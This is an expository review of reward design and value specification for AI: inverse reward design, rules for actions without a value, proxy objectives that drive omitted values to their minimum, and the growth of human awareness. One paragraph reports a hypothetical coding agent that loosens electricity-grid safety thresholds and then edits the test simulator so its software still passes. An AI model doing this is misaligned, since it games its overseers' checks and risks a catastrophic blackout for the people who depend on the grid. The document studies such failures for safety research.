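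## A robot that meets lava: rules for options without a value

An AI still has to decide how to treat an action that has no transferred value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this problem in robotics. An engineer, Alice, wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores Rob's routes, with only lawns and dirt paths in mind, but Rob then encounters lava.

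Alice's terrain classifier has no category for lava, so it assigns lava an arbitrary category, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary score. Rob may therefore drive straight into the lava. In causal abstraction terms, the state map τ is defined for lava but maps it to the wrong state.

### What a missing penalty means

Inverse reward design treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The method assumes that she picked a reward that makes Rob behave well in the training environment, the one she had in mind. A route has a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. Alice's true weights w say how much each feature matters, so the route's true reward is the weighted sum w·φ. Let φ₀ be the average features of the routes that Rob takes in training when it follows the written reward. Then

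P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ₀),

where a larger β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each set of true weights:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ₀) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Without it, the inference would favour weights that give every route a high reward.

The training environment contains no lava, so every reward Alice could have written leads to routes with zero lava squares. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). Rob learns about the weight Alice puts on grass, but if it initially assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, whatever the other weights are, it still does so afterwards.

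Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards, and the other treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good routes.

### Planning for the worst weights

Suppose the direct route to the target crosses one lava square and is worth 5 plus the weight on lava, while a detour is worth 3.

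| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises the average score drives through the lava, just as it would if it knew that lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and choose the route whose worst score is highest, which here is the detour.

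The outcome of worst-case planning depends on where the zero point is set. Suppose the robot considers two sets of weights possible. The first route scores 10 under one set and 2 under the other, while the second route scores 1 and 3. Their worst scores are 2 and 1, so the robot picks the first route. If we instead measure all features relative to the second route, the first route scores 9 and −1, and the second scores 0 under both sets. The robot now picks the second route, although neither the routes nor its beliefs have changed.

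The choice of zero point therefore needs a reason. Putting it at the starting state makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. If it is instead at the average features from training, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour, and this worked best in an initial comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary.

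Taking the worst weights separately for each square was also much safer than taking them for the route as a whole. When each square is judged separately, one sampled set of weights can penalize lava while another penalizes some other terrain. Judging the whole route requires a single set that penalizes all of them at once, which a small sample may not contain.

### Avoiding lava, and gold

The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In the harder experiments, Alice's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and Rob saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. Success was measured by the share of runs in which Rob touched lava.

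Inverse reward design with worst-case planning did substantially better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. It did about as well with a reward fitted directly to the 50 numbers as with terrain labels that included lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier labeled some lava squares as target, which hid that they were unfamiliar.

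The method also helps when a familiar sign stops being reliable. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but later one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Alice's reward could have depended on either sensor, so Rob went to a target on which both agreed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In the route table, gold would have the same three possible weights as lava, so Rob would go around it too. The inference also requires the true reward to be among the candidates. If Rob described terrain by its colour values, for example, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what Alice wants.

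Later methods let designers adjust how cautious a robot is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations and includes a grid with one tile of unknown value. Going through the tile scores 8.0 on average and going around it scores 5.2. When the method subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the score for going through falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around. One standard deviation is therefore 2.65 points, so if the detour still scored 5.2, subtracting about 1.06 standard deviations would be enough to change the decision.

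A robot can also gather information before it commits to an option. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), a damaged robot ran two fairly low-risk tests of its abilities and used the results to judge hazardous ground it had not tried. Testing its abilities this way let it keep more of its missions than a plain policy under the same kind of risk limit. Under stricter limits, it chose fewer impossible routes but gave up more missions.

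### Five rules for actions without a value

Suppose a robot has to take medicine to a village at the foot of a loose slope, and it has four options. People can describe two of them, waiting and taking the road. The other two are long sequences of tiny weight shifts that carry the robot down the slope. These have no human counterpart, so value transfer through actions gives them no score.

| Action | Human counterpart | True value if the road is dry | True value if the road is flooded |
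|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | empty intervention | −3 | −3 |
| Take the road | take the road | +5 | −2 |
| Sequence A (arrives early) | none | +20 | +20 |
| Sequence B (starts a landslide) | none | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The robot has to apply the same rule to both sequences, because their values are the information it lacks.

| Rule | Score for A and B | Choice if the road is dry | Choice if the road is flooded |
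|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them | none | road (+5) | road (−2) |
| Score them zero | 0 | road (+5) | A or B (+20 or −1,000) |
| Treat them as doing nothing | −3 | road (+5) | road (−2) |
| Assume the worst | −1,000 | road (+5) | road (−2) |
| Ask a person | the person's answer | A, if the answers are right (+20) | A, if the answers are right (+20) |

**Scoring zero** is harmless on a dry day because the road scores higher, at +5. In a flood the mapped actions are worth −2 and −3, so both unjudged sequences score higher than they do. If the robot picks between those sequences at random, the expected value is −490. The rule therefore selects unjudged actions when all the familiar options are bad, which is when people are likely to be under the most pressure. As with the lamp, the result depends on the scale, because adding 10 to the value of every mapped action would make the robot take the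 road again.

A score of zero would be a fair average if there were 50 sequences like A for every one like B, since 50 × 20 = 1,000. But if B uses less battery than A, the robot will choose B every time.

**Treating the action as doing nothing** avoids the problem with the zero point. Doing nothing always has a counterpart in the human model, so an action with the same score can tie with the best mapped action but never beat it. Ties are still dangerous. If the road were worth −4, waiting would be the best mapped action, and A and B would tie with it at −3. The rule also fails if the robot applies it to each part of a plan separately, because "take the road" and "take the road and run sequence B on the way" would then have the same score.

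Doing nothing may itself be harmful. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to limit an AI's effects, repeats the example of a self-driving car that crashes if it stops acting as it enters a curve. The review also describes two other ways to define an undisturbed world. If the AI compares everything with the world as it was when it started, it has a reason to undo changes that people make. If it compares everything with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own earlier actions, even if people have come to rely on them.

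**Assuming the worst.** In the table, this rule leads to the same choices as removal. The two rules differ when the mapped actions are all worse than the worst possible result of an unmapped one. If waiting and taking the road were worth −2,000 and −1,500, a robot that knew neither unmapped sequence could be worse than −1,000 would rightly try one, while removal would forbid both. Without a known limit on the harm, assuming the worst always has the same effect as removal.

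**Removal** avoids the landslide on both days but gives up sequence A. We lose much more if we apply the rule to everything an AI can do, because only about 4 in 10¹⁸ of the interventions on the 99 voters had a counterpart. A person thinks of "take the road" as one action, but the robot carries it out through a series of commands, each setting the speed of one wheel for a hundredth of a second. Very few of these commands have a human counterpart by themselves, so a strict ban on unmapped actions would probably leave the robot unable to drive.

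A looser ban could allow "take the road" as a bundle and let the robot choose the wheel speeds. This makes the rule usable, but the robot can then carry out an allowed action in a rare and harmful way, as the AI did when it set the two halves of the room to 80 and −38°C. Neither version of the ban stops actions that the intervention map records as doing nothing.

**Asking a person.** Only this rule can find sequence A without risking B, provided the person can tell them apart. Suppose the road is flooded, and the robot has found one sequence that is equally likely to be A or B. The person always approves A but wrongly approves B with probability e. The expected value of asking is

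½ · 20 + ½ · (−1,000e − 2(1 − e)) = 9 − 499e.

This is better than taking the road only if e is below about 2.2 percent. The person can't follow the weight shifts, so they have to judge a prediction of the result. That prediction may mislead them, as the picture of the glass diamond did.

### Choosing what to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential, and several later methods include them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the designer choose between reward functions, and they select the questions that should reveal the most. Their method substantially outperformed the original in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as evidence of the intended reward. *CRED*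 (2026) designs the environments in which people compare routes, and it learned their preferences more accurately and efficiently than earlier methods.

These methods reduce the designer's need to think of everything at once. But if lava's weight is independent of the other weights, the answers can determine it only if some environment or question involves lava.

A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from what people choose. The LessWrong post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes experiments on a 20 × 20 grid with lava, in which the person and the robot may have different options. In one type of case, the best option is available only to the robot. If the robot assumes the person could have chosen that option too, it will treat their choice of something else as evidence against that option. An AI could make the same mistake about every unmapped action, since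 people never choose actions they cannot conceive of.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) traces wrong objectives to a related gap between what people expect an agent to do and what it does. The paper proposes an interactive algorithm that works out a user's true goal from information the user gave while mistaken about the agent.

### What happens to the values an objective leaves out

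One reason to distrust unjudged options is a theorem about objectives that leave out part of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of L attributes. People's utility rises with each attribute, but the robot's objective, the proxy, counts only some of them. The theorem assumes the following:

- Utility and the proxy are continuous. The proxy rises strictly with every attribute that it counts.
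- All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and having more of any attribute uses more of it.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot can trade any attribute for any other, and it keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute included in the proxy. This would give a higher score, so the state would not be final.

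Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
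|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the middle row it does harm, while the proxy continues to rise.

The loss here is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. According to a summary in the paper's NeurIPS reviews, which puts the second condition more simply, the agent does arbitrarily badly if the world contains arbitrarily bad states. The meta-review mentions doubts about how well the results apply to current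 systems.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the robot must keep the omitted attributes constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't improve and utility stays at 16. Under worst-case assumptions, the robot might destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

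Updating the proxy works better, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast for people to respond. People choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At the start, revenue adds 0.5 and well-being only about 0.07, so a proxy of revenue and engagement is a good choice. When all four attributes reach 5, each adds 0.1, and people stop the robot with utility at 20, the highest possible.

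Incomplete contracts raise a similar problem, because they do not specify what should happen in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose using economic and legal research on such contracts to study AI objectives.

### Are the most dangerous options unmapped?

Removing unmapped actions might be worth the drawbacks if the most dangerous actions were mainly unmapped. One argument that they are is that fine control can produce outcomes that coarse control cannot. For example, a thermostat can't burn the person in the chair while keeping the room's mean temperature at 21°C, but an AI that controls each half of the room separately can.

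An action can be very precise and still have a counterpart in the human model. For example, setting the two halves to 80°C and −38°C counts as "set the mean to 21". Forcing all 33 votes in a group takes more control than forcing one, but only forcing all 33 has a counterpart.

As with the forced vote, one can complete an unmapped action in any one context by setting every other low-level variable to the value it would take anyway. The completed action does the same harm, and it has a counterpart as long as τ covers the resulting state. The worst result among mapped actions is therefore at least as bad as the worst among unmapped ones.

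This argument has practical limits because an AI may be able to change one variable but not set all of them, and it may not know the context. The argument also doesn't apply to actions that lead to states τ does not cover, such as the tank of carbon dioxide made from the diamond. People have no judgement of these states, so the definitions don't limit how bad they might be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the attributes that an objective omits, not the actions that a person can't describe, so it doesn't show that danger lies in unmapped actions either. For example, a recommender can reduce well-being by showing more clickbait, which is easy to describe. The theorem gives a reason to worry about what U and τ leave out, whether or not the action has a counterpart. Removing unmapped actions could still help if it left the AI unable to sacrifice omitted attributes for the ones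 its objective includes, but the theorem doesn't establish when that happens.

People can describe many catastrophic actions in a few words, such as opening a dam or releasing a pathogen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This risks a catastrophic blackout, but an engineer would immediately understand both steps.

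A small error in the value of a familiar state can also make an agent choose badly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pursue a final goal with a large reward M or stay at an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards it. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate goal a reward of M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can try again. If M is 1,000 and each round takes 100 steps, pursuing the final goal earns an average of 10 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 50, so the agent stays there forever.

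Most unmapped actions are trivial. Naiff and Goel point out that any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and that almost none of these changes matter to people. Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent acting at random on the electricity grid would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because even getting a change to the grid's software accepted takes competence.

The claim that danger is concentrated in unmapped actions can mean two things. Suppose an AI has 100 mapped actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a million unmapped actions, 100 of them dangerous.

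| | Mapped | Unmapped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 10 | 100 |
| Share that are dangerous | 10% | 0.01% |

About 91 percent of the dangerous actions are unmapped, but a mapped action is 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an unmapped one. Removing the unmapped actions eliminates those dangerous ones, along with 999,900 harmless ones. Ten dangerous mapped actions remain, and whether the AI takes one of them depends on whether their transferred values are right. Opening the dam would score very low, but setting the room to 80 and −38°C would score highest.

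The low share of dangerous unmapped actions is not a reason to allow them all, because an AI searches for actions that score well. Marklund and colleagues study this effect for objectives that score only outcomes, as value transfer through outcomes does. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences an objective must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above a chosen safety level:

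information ≥ D / p.

p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any single outcome. D measures how far the safety level exceeds what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If those two levels are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

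The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal values but assumes the same independence between groups. Human values are more regular than that, since someone who objects to one landslide will object to most others. An AI may therefore need much less information than the bound suggests.

Designers can also limit the search. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its objective minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, the agent can improve on the baseline even if its objective contains very little information, provided the penalty has the right strength. The penalty makes the agent less likely to choose a rare harmful action, mapped or unmapped, without anyone listing such actions. But the theorem shows only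 that a suitable strength exists, and a stronger penalty also makes the agent less likely to find sequence A.

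## Drug interactions and new chess concepts: enlarging the human model

The rules for handling options without a value all leave the human model unchanged. Even asking a person helps only if that person has concepts for what the action would do. The remaining approach is to add what the human model lacks and then give it a value.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives the example of someone who takes a medicine and drinks orange juice. She values the juice the same whether or not she takes the medicine, because she believes the two are causally unrelated. If she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect, her preferences should change. Vassend works out which parts of the person's utility function have to change and which can stay.

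### Value flows from effects to causes

Vassend defines the conditional value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Suppose juice alone is worth 4 to the patient, medicine alone 9, and both together 13. The juice adds 4 whether or not she takes the medicine (13 − 9 = 4), so the two are value independent. Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, subtraction is the only definition of conditional value that does not depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Giving unmapped actions a default score of zero did depend on where it is set.

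Under his value causal Markov condition, once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value is independent of everything except its causes. For example, once we fix whether the juice quenches the patient's thirst and whether the side effect occurs, the medicine no longer affects the value the juice adds.

The condition mirrors a standard principle about probability. If someone already knows a variable's direct causes, only learning about its effects can further help them predict it. Probabilities therefore pass from causes to effects, and values pass in the opposite direction.

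Vassend argues that a cause can influence later events only through its direct effects, so once those are fixed, nothing further downstream should change what the cause adds. He also borrows from causal decision theory the idea that an intervention should be judged only by its effects, and that utilities should stay the same wherever the intervention leaves the causal graph unchanged. The condition exempts a variable's own causes, so people may still care how something came about, such as whether an argument or a threat changed a vote.

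The condition applies only to models with value sufficiency, meaning they include every shared effect of any two of their variables. The patient's first model lacks value sufficiency because it omits the side effect.

### Adding the side effect

When the condition holds, total value is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(all variables) = Σ u(X | direct effects of X).

Suppose the medicine relieves pain but tastes bitter, while the juice quenches thirst and tastes good. The patient then learns that taking them together causes stomach cramps. In the larger model, juice and medicine each have a new direct effect, so she has to reconsider their terms and add one for the cramps.

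| Term | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relieved | 10 | 10 |
| Thirst quenched | 3 | 3 |
| Medicine, given its direct effects | −1 | −1 (reconsidered, but the same) |
| Juice, given its direct effects | 1 | 1 without cramps, 0 with cramps |
| Cramps | not in the model | −20 |

The value of taking both falls from 13 to −8, while juice alone is still worth 4 and medicine alone 9. The juice now adds 4 without the medicine and −17 with it, so the two are no longer value independent.

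The number of terms to revise depends on how many variables directly cause the new one, not on the size of the model. Dividing values into terms also reduces the number of initial judgements. Vassend's main example is a model of antibiotic treatment with eight two-valued variables. Valuing every combination separately would take 2⁸ = 256 judgements, while his rough upper bound for the term-by-term method is 64.

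### What the AI's actions are worth in the larger model

Suppose the patient has taken the medicine and is about to drink the juice. An AI can take the juice away or prevent the cramps directly. Before the discovery, the cramps are a left-out variable, so ω_τ maps the act of preventing them to nothing.

| Action | Counterpart in the old model | Value in the old model | Counterpart in the larger model | Value in the larger model |
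|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | empty intervention | 13 | empty intervention | −8 |
| Take the juice away | juice ← none | 9 | juice ← none | 9 |
| Prevent the cramps | empty intervention | 13 | cramps ← none | 13 |

In the old model, value transfer through outcomes makes the same mistakes as value transfer through actions, because τ does not record the cramps. Both methods rank doing nothing above taking the juice away. In the larger model, both rank the three actions correctly.

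The two methods again give different values if the AI blocks the chemical reaction that causes the cramps. The patient's model still leaves out the reaction, so ω_τ maps this action to nothing and value transfer through actions gives it −8. Value transfer through outcomes gives it 13, because τ now records that there are no cramps. Adding one variable that people care about is therefore enough to correct the values that transfer through outcomes gives to all actions affecting that variable. To correct the values given by transfer through actions, a person may also have to add the intermediate causes that the AI can act on.

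Enlarging the model can also give an unmapped action a counterpart. If a person replaces the mean temperature of a room with separate temperatures for its two halves, heating only the first half becomes "first half ← 80". But in the election, a political scientist would have to track all 99 votes to give every forced vote a counterpart, and the model would no longer be coarse.

### Who finds the missing variable?

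Vassend's method applies once someone has discovered the cramps. The patient then has to supply the −20 herself, and someone has to draw the new causal arrows correctly. Vassend leaves to future work both uncertainty about the causal graph and ways of coping with shared effects that may still be missing.

An AI with a detailed model could point out missing effects. But in that model, juice and medicine share countless effects, including the exact volume of liquid in the patient's stomach. Vassend advises people to start with the variables they consider relevant and add a shared effect if it turns out to be important. To follow this advice, an AI would need some idea of which effects the patient will find important before she has heard of them.

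It would also need to extend τ to the new variable. The patient can check a claim about cramps by waiting to see whether she gets them. If nobody can observe the new variable, she has to trust the AI's translation. If that kind of translation is wrong, a person could mistake a glass copy for a diamond.

### Preferences before and after a discovery

Decision theorists study such discoveries under the name "growing awareness." Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask how rational people's beliefs and preferences should change when they discover a new possibility. In one of their examples, Europeans already knew that sex could transmit diseases, but syphilis was a new consequence that nobody could have included in earlier decisions.

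In their framework, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot describe this change, because it only rules out states already in the model.

Karni and Vierø connect the person's preferences before and after the discovery with an axiom called invariant risk preferences. It requires her to rank lotteries over the old consequences exactly as she did before. A second axiom, awareness consistency, requires her to keep her ranking of two acts if they differ only in the old states. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, these imply that the new utility function extends the old one. They also imply that any two old states s and s′ that she considered possible keep their relative probabilities:

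P_new(s) / P_new(s′) = P_old(s) / P_old(s′).

Under reverse Bayesianism, adding new states to a model reduces the probabilities of the old states by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Ordinary Bayesian learning also preserves these ratios, but it removes states and raises the probabilities of the ones that remain.

Suppose a patient thinks that a new medicine will relieve her pain with probability 0.8 and have no effect with probability 0.2. She then discovers that it can cause cramps instead, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. If she valued relief at 10 and no effect at 0, she keeps those utilities.

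But the axioms do not fix the utility of the cramps. If it is −20, the medicine is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2 and she should take it, but if it is −200, the medicine is worth −12.8 and she should not. Either choice is consistent with all her preferences from before the discovery.

She also supplies the 0.1 herself. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply a person's starting probabilities either. Karni and Vierø (2014) later extend the theory to people who expect discoveries they cannot yet imagine, and assign a utility to these unknown consequences. This could represent a patient's general wariness of new medicines, but she could not use it to work out how bad a particular side effect is once she learns of it.

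The axiom of invariant risk preferences also assumes that the old consequences were described fully enough. In the juice example, taking both without cramps is worth 13 before and after the discovery, as the axiom requires. But the two values match only if "taking both" already meant "taking both without cramps" before the discovery, when the patient could not have made that distinction.

### When a new possibility changes old beliefs

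The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, a possibility he had not considered. He now thinks an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and he does not seem irrational.

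Steele and Stefánsson also discuss a coin example by Mahtani. A person about to see a fair coin tossed believes tails always shows a lion, so she gives heads and a lion a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If she gives Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, then under reverse Bayesianism she would lower both heads and the lion to 0.45. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.4.

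Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the restricted models its supporters developed it for. They also say it holds more generally under some conditions, mainly that the discovery does not favour either of the two old possibilities over the other. They do not consider this a substantive rule, because the conclusion follows from the conditions by logic alone. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) argues that no plausible restriction of the general principle gives the right results.

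Steele and Stefánsson take a person's basic values as given and defend a principle about preferences called Preference Awareness Reflection. If someone expects only to become more aware, she should not predict that her ranking of two actions will change. Otherwise she would be willing to pay now to stop herself from choosing freely later, when she knows more. So a patient who expects to reject a treatment once she has heard about all its effects already has a reason to reject it.

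This principle constrains the patient's predictions but not her eventual preferences. Before the discovery, she had no reason to expect that she would stop wanting juice with her medicine. She can stop wanting it afterwards without having been irrational at either time. The principle does not apply to experiences that transform a person's fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that experimenting with planetary-scale geoengineering might be such an experience for the global community.

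### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Adding a variable to the human model helps only if people can learn what it means. People already know what cramps are, but an AI may rely on concepts that have no name. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level without studying human games.

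They searched for new concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines from its search. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z_chosen ≥ v · z_worse at every step, where z is the network's internal activity. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Each vector represents a candidate concept.
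3. They kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know the concept could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They kept only vectors that patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that remained.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates remained. Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept to them.

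| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to the same square. This let White give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Without the weakness, White would have had a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two afterwards.

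Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if we treat the concepts as 13 separate observations, the standard error must be at least 0.3 given these counts. In the most favourable case, the average gain is still more than twice the standard error, so the improvement is probably not just luck.

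The cause of the improvement is less clear. The new puzzles may have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues also taught an earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from concept examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

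The study also does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The search covered only concepts that a single vector can represent, and kept only those that another program could learn quickly. The students were among the world's best players, and even they found some of the ideas hard to spot after seeing the solutions. A patient or a voter would start with much less expertise.

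### What chess makes easy

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a concept is useful there than in science or medicine. The rules define a win, ratings measure players' strength, and researchers can mark an answer by comparing it with AlphaZero's move.

The grandmasters, too, already wanted to win before they learned anything from AlphaZero. A new concept could change how they pursued that goal without changing what they valued. If provoking a pawn move raises the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, its value to someone who cares only about winning is exactly that 0.1 increase.

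In Vassend's terms, such a concept can matter for a decision even though its own term is zero, because all its value comes from its effects. Similarly, a person who wants light needs to learn that closing the wire-cutter hidden in the desk darkens the lamp, but does not need to value the cutter separately. When a new variable matters only through things people already value, a correct causal model is enough to determine how good or bad it is.

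Other discoveries add a variable whose value cannot be derived from its effects. Suppose an AI finds that a common painkiller causes a few minutes of distress during deep sleep, which patients never remember and which affects nothing else. Once the human model includes this distress, the AI's action of preventing it has a counterpart, "distress ← none". But since the distress has no effects, people have to judge its value directly. All of patients' preferences before the discovery are compatible with a value of either 0 or −20. Two patients could understand the finding equally well and still disagree about whether to give up the painkiller.
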